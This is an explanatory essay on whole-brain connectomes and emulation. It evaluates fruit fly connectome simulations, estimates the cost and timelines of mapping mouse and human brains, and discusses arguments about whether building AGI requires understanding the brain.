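*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented a connectome of a whole female fruit fly brain. It used electron microscope images that another group had released. Software traced the neurons through the images, and then research groups, two dedicated teams and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The corrections took 33 person-years, according to Mineault. The map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Other software used the images to predict the chemical each neuron releases, which usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

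This map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs.

In September 2026, a large collaboration published a connectome of a male fruit fly that includes the brain, the nerve cord and the intact neck between them, so researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) gives the final count as 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how seven microscopes imaged the tissue for 13 months. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took an estimated 44 person-years.

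*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts the number of connections at 125 million. Even this is incomplete, because Berg and colleagues could assign both ends to proofread neurons for only about 40% of the connections their software detected.

Just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly's brain are absent from females or differ in form between the sexes. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, these neurons are concentrated in regions associated with decisions, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same in both sexes. This helps biologists decide where to look for the causes of courtship or aggression, but they need a simulation to predict what the circuits do.

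### Predicting feeding and grooming

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the female connectome into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Every neuron had the same threshold, resting voltage and time constants, which the team took from earlier studies. Each connection's strength was its number of synapses times a single constant, with a minus sign if the sending neuron appeared to be inhibitory. That constant was the only value the team had to fit. According to Minnick and colleagues, the team chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons would activate MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

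With the real wiring, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only one of 100 simulations.

A harder test involved 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The researchers stimulated each type in the model, then used light to activate the same type in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them produced it. So did four of the other 95. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been correct for 87%, because only 14 types moved the proboscis. Identifying ten of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive than the overall accuracy.

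Some predictions were new to biologists. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The researchers also tested the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, even though the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would activate it. Recordings from living flies matched the prediction. When the researchers silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group activated the grooming neuron too, which suggests that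 those three normally block the second group's effect.

Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues were able to test, or 84% if the test of 106 types is excluded. One error involved Phantom, a neuron that makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. Phantom had no effect in the model because every neuron there is silent until something stimulates it, so there was nothing to inhibit. The model also failed to predict the importance of a neuron called Usnea. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron, so Usnea, like some of the worm's neurons, probably relies on chemical signals that the wiring diagram omits.

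These results are weak evidence against the computation reading of the worm argument. The model omits dendrites and ion channels, yet it predicted which of thousands of neurons take part in a reflex. But predicting whether a motor neuron fires is a coarse test, and the team did not expect the predicted firing rates to be accurate.

### Training a model of the visual system

Another way to deal with missing values is to let training choose them. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Many of these neurons do not spike, so the team used graded voltages, as in the simple worm model described earlier.

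The worm model has 3,916 unknown values. The fly model has about 150 times as many neurons but only 734 unknowns, because a fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, each with its own column of neurons behind it. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties, so they needed only two values for each type of neuron and one for each kind of connection between types. This assumption would help much less with the worm, because OpenWorm's planned 128 types would average fewer than three neurons each.

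The team set the values without using any recordings of neural activity. They trained the network, together with a small decoder, to work out how things were moving in video clips. They reasoned that if the real wiring could do the fly's job with certain values, those values might be close to the fly's own. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, those ten correctly predicted whether a neuron prefers light to get brighter or darker for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists knew. They also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that first detect the direction of motion.

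Predicting neural activity well required both the wiring and the training. With the real wiring but random values, the network predicted responses to brightening and darkening well but responses to the direction of motion poorly. Predictions were also poor when networks were trained on the same task but given only which cell types connect to each other.

Even with both, only some of the 50 versions had a type of neuron called T4c that preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward group did best on the video task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 for the downward group. The lobster's stomach circuit presents a similar problem, but here one measurement solves much of it. When the team kept only the versions in which T4c preferred upward motion, those versions also matched real flies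 for two of the neurons that send signals to T4c.

### Running a brain and nerve cord without training

Minnick and colleagues wanted to know how much of a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring alone. They used a connectome of a female's brain and nerve cord, which appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. They turned it into a network of 172,433 neurons, kept all of Shiu and colleagues' values, and trained nothing. (The count includes 6,404 cells that the map labels as something other than neurons, but these have hardly any synapses.)

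The team first tested 15 pathways whose role in the living fly was already known. In each test, they stimulated one group of neurons and measured the response of a particular target. They had written down beforehand what would count as success. They also ran every test on a rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and its sign but had randomly chosen partners. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target in the real wiring, fail in the rewired network, and meet the team's criterion for the animal's behaviour.

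| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar taste, bitter taste, two tests of escape from approaching objects, two of steering, front-leg grooming |
| Worked at least partly after the team added a connection or background activity (3) | The giant fibre's output, another steering neuron, a neuron for forward walking |
| Activated leg neurons, but the model could not show the direction of walking (1) | Backward walking |
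| Failed (4) | Sugar taste on the legs, one group of approach detectors acting alone, two other types of visual neuron |

Two of the passes are weaker evidence than they look. The steering test required that stimulating a neuron on one side increase the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The sugar result is less surprising than the others because Shiu and colleagues had chosen the one fitted constant to produce that response, although in a different fly's connectome.

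The share of a neuron's input that a pathway supplies explains many of the results. Pathways onto a single identified neuron worked, at least when stimulated strongly enough, if they supplied about 2% or more of that neuron's input. The seven that supplied 0.03% or less did not work. The exact boundary depends on the strength the model gives each synapse, but experimenters could test whether living flies have a similar one.

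Other failures had more specific causes. In a real fly, the giant fibre connects to a motor neuron partly through gap junctions, which the connectome does not show. It shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, and these were too few to make the motor neuron fire. When the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the pathway worked.

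The steering problem came from missing background activity. DNa02 turns a real fly by shortening the strides of the legs on its own side. In a silent network, the leg neurons aren't firing, so DNa02 can't reduce their activity. When the researchers gave every neuron a weak random input averaging two signals a second, DNa02 reduced activity on its own side, but the effect fell just short of their threshold. The same input also weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed its test.

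The model simulated smell wrongly for several reasons. In a real fly, between 5% and 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, respond to any one odour. In the model 68% did, and the cells that responded most strongly were mostly the same for different odours. The software had wrongly predicted the chemical released by two large neurons called APL, which normally quieten the Kenyon cells but excited them in the model. Correcting that mistake reduced the share only to 42%. A bigger problem was that the model counted all the chemical synapses of 105 neurons nearer the antennae at full strength, although in real flies these neurons excite their neighbours largely through electrical connections. Reducing those synapses to 15% strength brought the typical share down to about 7%.

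### Putting the network in a body

Minnick and colleagues then connected the original network, without that reduction, to a simulated fly body. Twenty virtual flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, walked through nine arenas with walls and, in all, 32 odour sources. On average, they reached 95% of the sources. Flies with rewired networks reached 18%, those without a working mushroom body 11%, and a program that wandered at random 7%.

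The gap between 95% and 18% shows that the wiring matters, but it does not show that the connectome navigates. The researchers wrote by hand the rule that turns the fly by comparing the smell on the left and right of its head. The network contributes a number that sets whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how strongly. The team calculates it by subtracting the activity of neurons that promote avoidance from the activity of neurons that promote approach. The real wiring gave an average of 1.41, and the rewired network gave 0.11.

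In a separate arena with three odour sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none. When the team fixed the number at 1.44, the same flies reached all three every time, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. So a constant could replace the whole mushroom body for finding odours.

Two other tests did not depend on the steering rule. In the first, the team recorded a fly's leg commands and replayed them without sensory feedback from a slightly different starting direction. The flies reached only 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when their senses worked, so their success depended on continuous feedback rather than on a lucky sequence of steps. In the second, the team switched off all the turning rules and stimulated single neurons. Stimulating the steering neuron DNa01 turned the body towards the stimulated side, as it does in real flies, but stimulating DNa02 on either side alone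 had no clear effect.

The team also added a simple form of learning. When a real fly smells something while being punished, dopamine weakens the output synapses of its Kenyon cells, and the fly later avoids the smell. The virtual flies also learned to avoid the odour, and none of the 20 reached its source after training. But punishment without the smell also taught them to avoid it, because most of their Kenyon cells were active all the time. To make them learn only when the punishment came with the smell, the researchers had to weaken the 105 neurons' synapses to 15%, a correction based on measurements from living flies.

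### Judging a model by how its body moves

Tuthill and colleagues' digital sphinx, the virtual fly that walked realistically with a worm's connectome, shows why such controls are necessary. The trained network that moved the fly's legs had learned to imitate real flies through reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, so the walk is poor evidence of how well the worm's wiring controls legs. A better test of a connectome is to scramble it and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Even then, researchers have to find out which part of the behaviour comes from the wiring, as the experiment with the fixed number shows.

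According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the sphinx appeared two weeks after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's video showed a simulated fly brain controlling a body in a virtual world. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

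The 91% figure may come from Shiu and colleagues, since experiments confirmed the same share of their predictions and Philip Shiu has since moved to Eon. If so, it measures how well a brain model without a body predicted the results of experiments, mostly on feeding, and not how accurately the virtual fly behaves. The four ingredients also cannot explain how the fly walks. Eon used the 2024 brain map, which leaves out the nerve cord, so something else had to turn the brain's output into leg movements.

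The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports Eon Systems' claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body and produced several behaviours for the first time. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was published two days after the announcement and is more cautious. It calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a brain would control a virtual body, which is a fairer description than "uploaded". Andregg was right that the wiring captures a lot of information, as Shiu and colleagues' shuffled networks had already shown. But a video of a moving body cannot show that the model behind it is an emulation.

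The release of the male connectome in September prompted many similar videos, in which fly brains appeared to play Doom, work in Minecraft or control a robot. Mineault looked for the programs behind them and concluded that most of those he could find did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. Some trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and others trained the connectome itself. In either case, he wrote, "the connectome is beside the point", because the training could have produced the behaviour. He still considered a working loop through an intact connectome to be a research problem. A month later, Minnick and colleagues ran such a loop without training any part of it, but it relied on a steering rule they had written themselves.

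## Copying a brain as a route to general intelligence

The fly models depended on a nearly complete wiring diagram and on decades of knowledge about individual neurons. Anyone who tried to build AGI by copying a human brain would need both for its 86 billion neurons. Gaps in biological knowledge therefore directly limit what engineers can build by this route.

### The emulation argument

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the plan in 2008 in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (not the LessWrong post of the same name). Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, use the scan to model its parts and their connections, and run the model on a computer. The argument that this would work goes roughly as follows:

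1. A brain's abilities come from its parts and the way they interact.
2. At some level of detail, scientists can understand the parts well enough to simulate them accurately.
3. Some present or future computer can simulate a whole brain at that level.
4. So the simulation would have the abilities of the brain it copies.

Sandberg and Bostrom present premises 2 and 3 as assumptions, which attempts at emulation would test. If all the premises are true, a copy of a capable person's brain would be an AGI, and nobody would need a theory of intelligence to make it.

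Researchers could emulate a brain without fully understanding how it produces intelligence, but they would need to know which details of a neuron matter, and they do not. They would also need to know how a working brain behaves in order to test the copy.

### Recording what neurons do

As with the worm, modellers would need recordings of living neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Larval zebrafish, which are small and transparent, come closest. Microscopes can image about 80% of their brain, but too slowly to record each spike.

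The largest recordings in mice cover about one million of the brain's 70 million neurons and sample each one about twice a second. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) assumes that a full recording would sample every neuron 200 times a second. That is 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times as many as the largest recordings collect. Most of the unrecorded neurons are too deep for the microscopes to reach.

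These optical methods require genetically altered neurons, so researchers cannot use them in people. During brain operations, surgeons have inserted probes that record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record a whole human brain neuron by neuron. Anyone copying a human brain would therefore have to rely mostly on data from dead tissue.

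### Mapping the wiring

Dead tissue is easier to work with because researchers can slice it, share it among many microscopes and take as long as they like, but they have still mapped very little of any mammal's brain. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 proofreaders had finished correcting the software's tracing mistakes in only about 1,700 of them. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. When its makers released it, they had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

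Proofreading is slow because a single millimetre of a neuron's output fibre can run through 50,000 images, and one mistake can split the fibre or join it to another cell. Proofreading one large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours.

AI has already made mapping neurons much faster. In an early fly project, people needed about 11 hours to trace each neuron by hand. By the time of the whole-brain fly map, software did the first tracing and people spent about 19 minutes per neuron correcting it. In 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on the shapes of thousands of checked neurons. It joins neuron fragments and rejects combinations with implausible shapes. In a test on high-quality images, it let a proofreader check 84 times as much tissue in the same time, though the gain may be smaller on poorer images.

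The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It gives each one its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins, so software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a gap in the images.

### What a complete map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the 1986 worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 each. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030. Multiplying these prices by the number of neurons gives very rough totals:

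| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (proofreading a mouse neuron today) | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 (recent maps of small animals) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $12 (the $1,000 price divided by 84) | $830 million | $1 trillion |
| $1 (projection for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

The first and third rows leave out imaging, which a 2023 Wellcome Trust report put at $200–300 million for a mouse brain. Both rows probably overstate the cost of proofreading, because the $1,000 price is for large neurons and most of a mouse's neurons are small. Wellcome estimated that proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. If PATHFINDER works as well on a whole mouse brain as it did in its test, a map would cost about $1 billion, including imaging. Schons thinks $100 million and five years could be enough.

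Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. But finishing within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. If these were multi-beam machines, which Kording and colleagues price at up to about $10 million each, the microscopes alone could cost $300 billion. A map at $1 per neuron would therefore need a cheaper way to take the images. One promising candidate is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

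Storing the images is also difficult. At a resolution of ten nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The human figure is at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression software can shrink such images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the human ones to about 20 exabytes.

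### Running the model

Getting a computer big enough to run the model is a smaller problem. Schons estimates that a model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs) for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one. AI companies already have larger clusters than that.

Moving the data is harder, because neurons simulated on one chip must constantly send signals to neurons on others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the arithmetic speed of chips has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of fetching data from memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the speed of the links between chips by 1.4. Over ten years, these rates make arithmetic about 240 times faster, memory access ten times faster and the links five times faster.

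In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because of time spent waiting for data to move between GPUs. An AGI running at that speed would take three to six weeks to do eight hours' work. More seriously, the model was not a copy of a human brain, because the team estimated its wiring from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres.

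### The Human Brain Project and the missing test

The Human Brain Project is an expensive example of what can go wrong when researchers aim for size without a way to test for success. It grew out of Blue Brain, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started with IBM in 2005. In 2009, Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years.

Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, criticised Blue Brain for lacking a "well-defined criterion for judging success". Seung wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. When a rival at IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain in 2009, Markram called it a scam. Seung thought the same question applied to Markram's own work.

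Blue Brain's model needed testing because its makers had to guess so much. They had no wiring diagram of the cortex, so they placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue and put synapses where the branches came close together. They then removed many of these synapses to match the densities in real tissue. The project's 2024 model covers 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex. Its makers compared its responses with living animals' responses to whisker movements, although the model represents a part of the cortex that does not mainly deal with whiskers. As with the lobster's stomach circuit, even a good match would not have shown that the model's parameter values were right.

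Modellers now have at least one clear test in ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025. It gives a program ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. Blue Brain's critics were asking for a test that a model could fail, and this is one, although a model could also do well on it for the wrong reasons.

### Which details to copy

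Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending largely on whether the model's finest level of detail was whole neurons or molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the necessary level an open question. A faithful copy might need hormones, gap junctions and glial cells (the brain's cells other than neurons), as well as neurons and synapses. Zanichelli's group proposes collecting data on all of these from the same small animals, then checking which data a model needs.

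An emulation meant to serve as an AGI would need long-term plasticity. The models behind Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates leave it out, so a brain simulated with them could not form new memories or learn a new job, though it might answer questions about what the original person knew.

Seung's excerpt in Scientific American gives one reason human neurons might be easier to model than the worm's. A human brain, like the fly's visual system but unlike the worm's nervous system, has far fewer types of neuron than individual neurons. If neurons of the same type behave alike, biologists could model each type once and reuse that model many times. Most of the information would then be in the wiring, which would be no easier to map.

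### Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its molecules

If nobody can record the activity of a whole human brain, modellers will have to infer its neurons' functions from their structure. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls this step "functionalization" and treats it as a separate problem from scanning.

The program that Kording and colleagues proposed in March 2026, which would predict a synapse's behaviour from images of its molecules, is meant for this step. They call it an ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler. Researchers would:

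1. stimulate living tissue with light or drugs, and measure how its synapses and dendrites respond;
2. preserve the same tissue and image its structure and molecules;
3. train a program to predict the measurements from the images;
4. apply the program to images of brains that nobody has recorded.

For each synapse, the program would give a range of likely values for properties such as strength and speed. The proposal is attractive because it requires recordings of the brain's components but not of the whole brain. Kording and colleagues think training would probably need measurements from hundreds of classes of synapses and cells, each under several conditions. This is a lot of work, but the amount does not grow in proportion to the number of neurons.

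Some evidence suggests the method could work. In one part of the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength. But an image can show that a receptor is present without showing whether it works, and a neuron's behaviour also depends on recent activity that may leave no visible trace. Small errors in billions of estimates might also add up. Kording and colleagues raise these problems themselves and suggest starting with the retina, where experimenters can control the incoming light and record the resulting spikes. They accept that if the method does not work there, the programme has failed.

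### When researchers expect emulations

Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish brain within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects emulations of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. In *How far are we from human brain simulation* (May 2026), the Allen Institute in Seattle gave the same range for the fly and zebrafish, and called human emulation "likely a few decades away". The article is about the 2025 report, which one of the institute's researchers helped to write, so it is not independent support.

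Other estimates are later. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that researchers expect a mouse wiring diagram alone to take another 10 to 15 years. In a *PLOS One* survey covered by Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, neuroscientists' median estimates for emulating a brain were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. They gave a median probability of about 40% that anyone could, even in theory, create a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

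Better AI could bring these dates forward, but Schons doubts that it will do so dramatically, since much of the work involves handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. Wellcome's plan for the mouse had 20 microscopes running for about five years. Instant proofreading would save billions of dollars and many years of labour, but the imaging would still take about five years without more microscopes or faster ones.

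### What the gaps imply for this route

The worm argument is largely right about AGI built by copying a brain. Researchers would need an affordable map of a human brain, a way to infer what its neurons do, and a tested account of which details matter. They have none of these yet, even for a mouse. Emulating smaller brains would not produce AGI either, since a perfect emulation of a mouse could only do what a mouse can do.

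Even the optimistic forecast therefore puts AGI built by copying a brain about two decades away, and the surveyed neuroscientists' median estimate puts it about a century away. Those dates apply to AGI in general only if there is no other way to build it.

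## Whether designing intelligence requires understanding the brain

Copying a human brain would be slow because much of its biology is still unknown. If the worm argument is read as claiming that designing intelligence requires understanding the brain, every other route to AGI would be slow for the same reason.

The best-known case for this view comes from Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and set up a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves. In 2011 they wrote an essay for *MIT Technology Review* called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast a "singularity" by 2045, when machines would have far outrun human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their argument premise by premise, roughly as follows:

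1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, researchers need a detailed science of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent of a brain that they build from scratch.
3. They are unlikely to have any of these by 2045.
4. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Premise 3 rests largely on what Allen and Greaves called the *complexity brake*. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they typically need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress gets harder. Allen and Greaves thought the brain was an extreme case. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that "every individual structure and neural circuit has been individually refined by evolution" and the environment. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan does not show how the parts behave. They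 also thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and was not speeding up enough.

Premise 2 is less strict than the necessity reading, because it allows engineers to build something without studying the brain. But Allen and Greaves also wrote, in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, that "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". This makes understanding cognition a requirement for every route, and they gave little argument for it. AI Impacts also found too little support in the essay to judge its claims about the speed of progress, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed.

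### Koch's ten million years

Christof Koch, who had compared machine consciousness with the worm in 2008, became chief scientific officer of Allen's institute. In *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), he argued that fully understanding a living system requires probing a large fraction of the interactions among its parts.

Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains how Koch counted the possible groupings of neurons using Bell numbers, which give the number of ways to divide a set of things into groups. Three neurons have a Bell number of 5: they can be all together, all separate, or in any of three arrangements with one pair and one left over. Ten neurons have a Bell number of 115,975. Koch then used Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing power, to estimate that working through all the possibilities for the 2 million neurons of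 a visual cortex would take about 10 million years. Exponential growth doesn't help much because computing power would have to double about 30 million times to reach a Bell number that large.

Koch pointed out a way round this. Engineers group the components of an electronic circuit into modules and study how the modules interact, rather than testing every combination of components. If ten components form two modules of five, each module has a Bell number of 52 and the modules can be grouped in two ways, making 106 possibilities instead of 115,975.

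Nobody knows exactly where the brain's modules begin and end, or whether they stay the same from moment to moment. But the calculation counts every group of neurons as a possible interaction, even though most pairs of neurons never connect. The worm's wiring diagram rules out about 98% of the possible connections.

Koch was estimating the work needed to understand a brain completely. By the same count, a complete analysis of a language model with billions of weights would take far longer than 10 million years, but engineers built language models without one.

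### Kurzweil's reply

A week after the essay appeared, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had paraphrased the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, but had apparently neither read it nor answered its arguments.

In an argument that bears directly on the complexity brake, Kurzweil held that the genome contains the brain's design and is not very big. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of that describes the brain, which is 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

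If this is even roughly right, evolution cannot have specified each circuit separately. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of which neuron each synapse connects to would fill about 450 trillion bytes, 18 million times Kurzweil's figure. Most of the wiring must therefore come from rules that apply repeatedly during growth, and from learning.

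The biologist PZ Myers objected that the genome contains a set of molecular tools, not the brain's design. He argued that the brain develops through interactions between cells, and that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Myers was right that nobody could work out a brain from reading Kurzweil's million lines, because cells have to carry out the instructions and biologists cannot yet predict what a human cell will do.

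But engineers don't have to decode this particular recipe if they can find a short one for another system that learns and runs on hardware they already understand. Kurzweil's number makes such a recipe more plausible but can't prove that one exists, because a growing brain depends heavily on cells, which a computer doesn't have.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen differently, arguing that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. That is true in principle, but for intelligence this approach again means copying a brain.

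### Complicated mechanisms with simple functions

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes bases his optimism about AGI on the claim that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and write ordinary code to do the same thing.

His main example is the circuit that drives a lobster's stomach. Decades of work have not fully explained how its few dozen neurons produce their rhythm, but Byrnes says that anyone who needs a rhythm in an AGI can write one in a single line of Python. For three types of neuron that take turns to fire, the line could be based on this formula:

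active type = floor(3t / T) mod 3

Here t is the time, T is the length of one cycle, and "floor" means rounding down. The result cycles repeatedly through 0, 1 and 2. The formula does not include ion channels or synapses. A lobster could not use it, but an AGI does not need to control a lobster's stomach.

Byrnes also describes a circuit that the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 on a chip that software can rewire. A program tested many random arrangements of the chip's connections, kept the ones that did best at telling a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, and varied them to produce the next generation. The final circuit used only 37 logic gates, but some of its transistors were not working as on-off switches, parts of it seemed to influence each other electromagnetically, and it ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. A good physicist might need a long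 time to explain this circuit, but an engineer could do the same job by counting how often the signal rises in a hundredth of a second, which is 10 times for the low tone and 100 times for the high one.

This led Byrnes to suggest that human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm. Researchers know which human abilities they want to explain, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, but nobody has a list of everything a worm's nervous system is for. A neuron might release a molecule that slightly changes how the worm twitches, and so how visible it is to predators in a certain light. The molecule could be an adaptation that matters once every 12 generations, or it could just be waste.

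In the comments below the essay, one reader objected that Byrnes was comparing abstract principles in humans with molecular details in worms, and that humans are far more complicated at either level. Byrnes agreed, and added a paragraph clarifying that it would be much easier to explain how a worm flees from a predator than to explain human intelligence. He considers it hopeless, however, to explain everything the worm's nervous system does for its survival. The comparison therefore shows that biologists who study the worm have often set themselves a much broader task than AI engineers have, not that worms are harder to understand than people.

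Another reader asked whether AGI needed inspiration from the brain, since psychologists can study how people learn and solve problems without looking at neurons. Byrnes replied that he had not seen a convincing example of anyone getting from psychology to an algorithm without considering the brain's structure. The reader responded with three recent studies. A third commenter expected that AGI would eventually need brain-like chips to be affordable. Byrnes estimated that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much per hour as his local minimum wage.

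In both examples, though, people already knew what the circuit was for. Biologists could see that the stomach circuit produced a rhythm, and Thompson chose the tones himself. Nobody has an equally exact description of what the cortex does. Byrnes thinks it learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses the model to choose rewarding actions, partly by techniques nobody has identified. He calls his belief that researchers already vaguely understand this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". His argument is good evidence that engineers can ignore a messy mechanism once they know its function, but weaker evidence that the cortex's function is simple.

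### A microprocessor that neuroscience could not explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They took the idea from Lazebnik's broken radio but chose the more complicated MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

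Jonas and Kording thus had a perfect connectome, the exact behaviour of every component, and a record of every transistor's activity. They applied several standard methods to these data:

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were necessary for only one of the three games | No transistor is specific to a game; they carry out simple steps such as addition |
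| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed tuned to certain brightnesses | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions had their own rhythms, rather like brain waves | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | The analysis found some real influences | It also missed one, from the accumulator (a small store for results) to other stores in Pitfall |
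| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Electrical engineering students learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. None of the methods produced a description close to this one.

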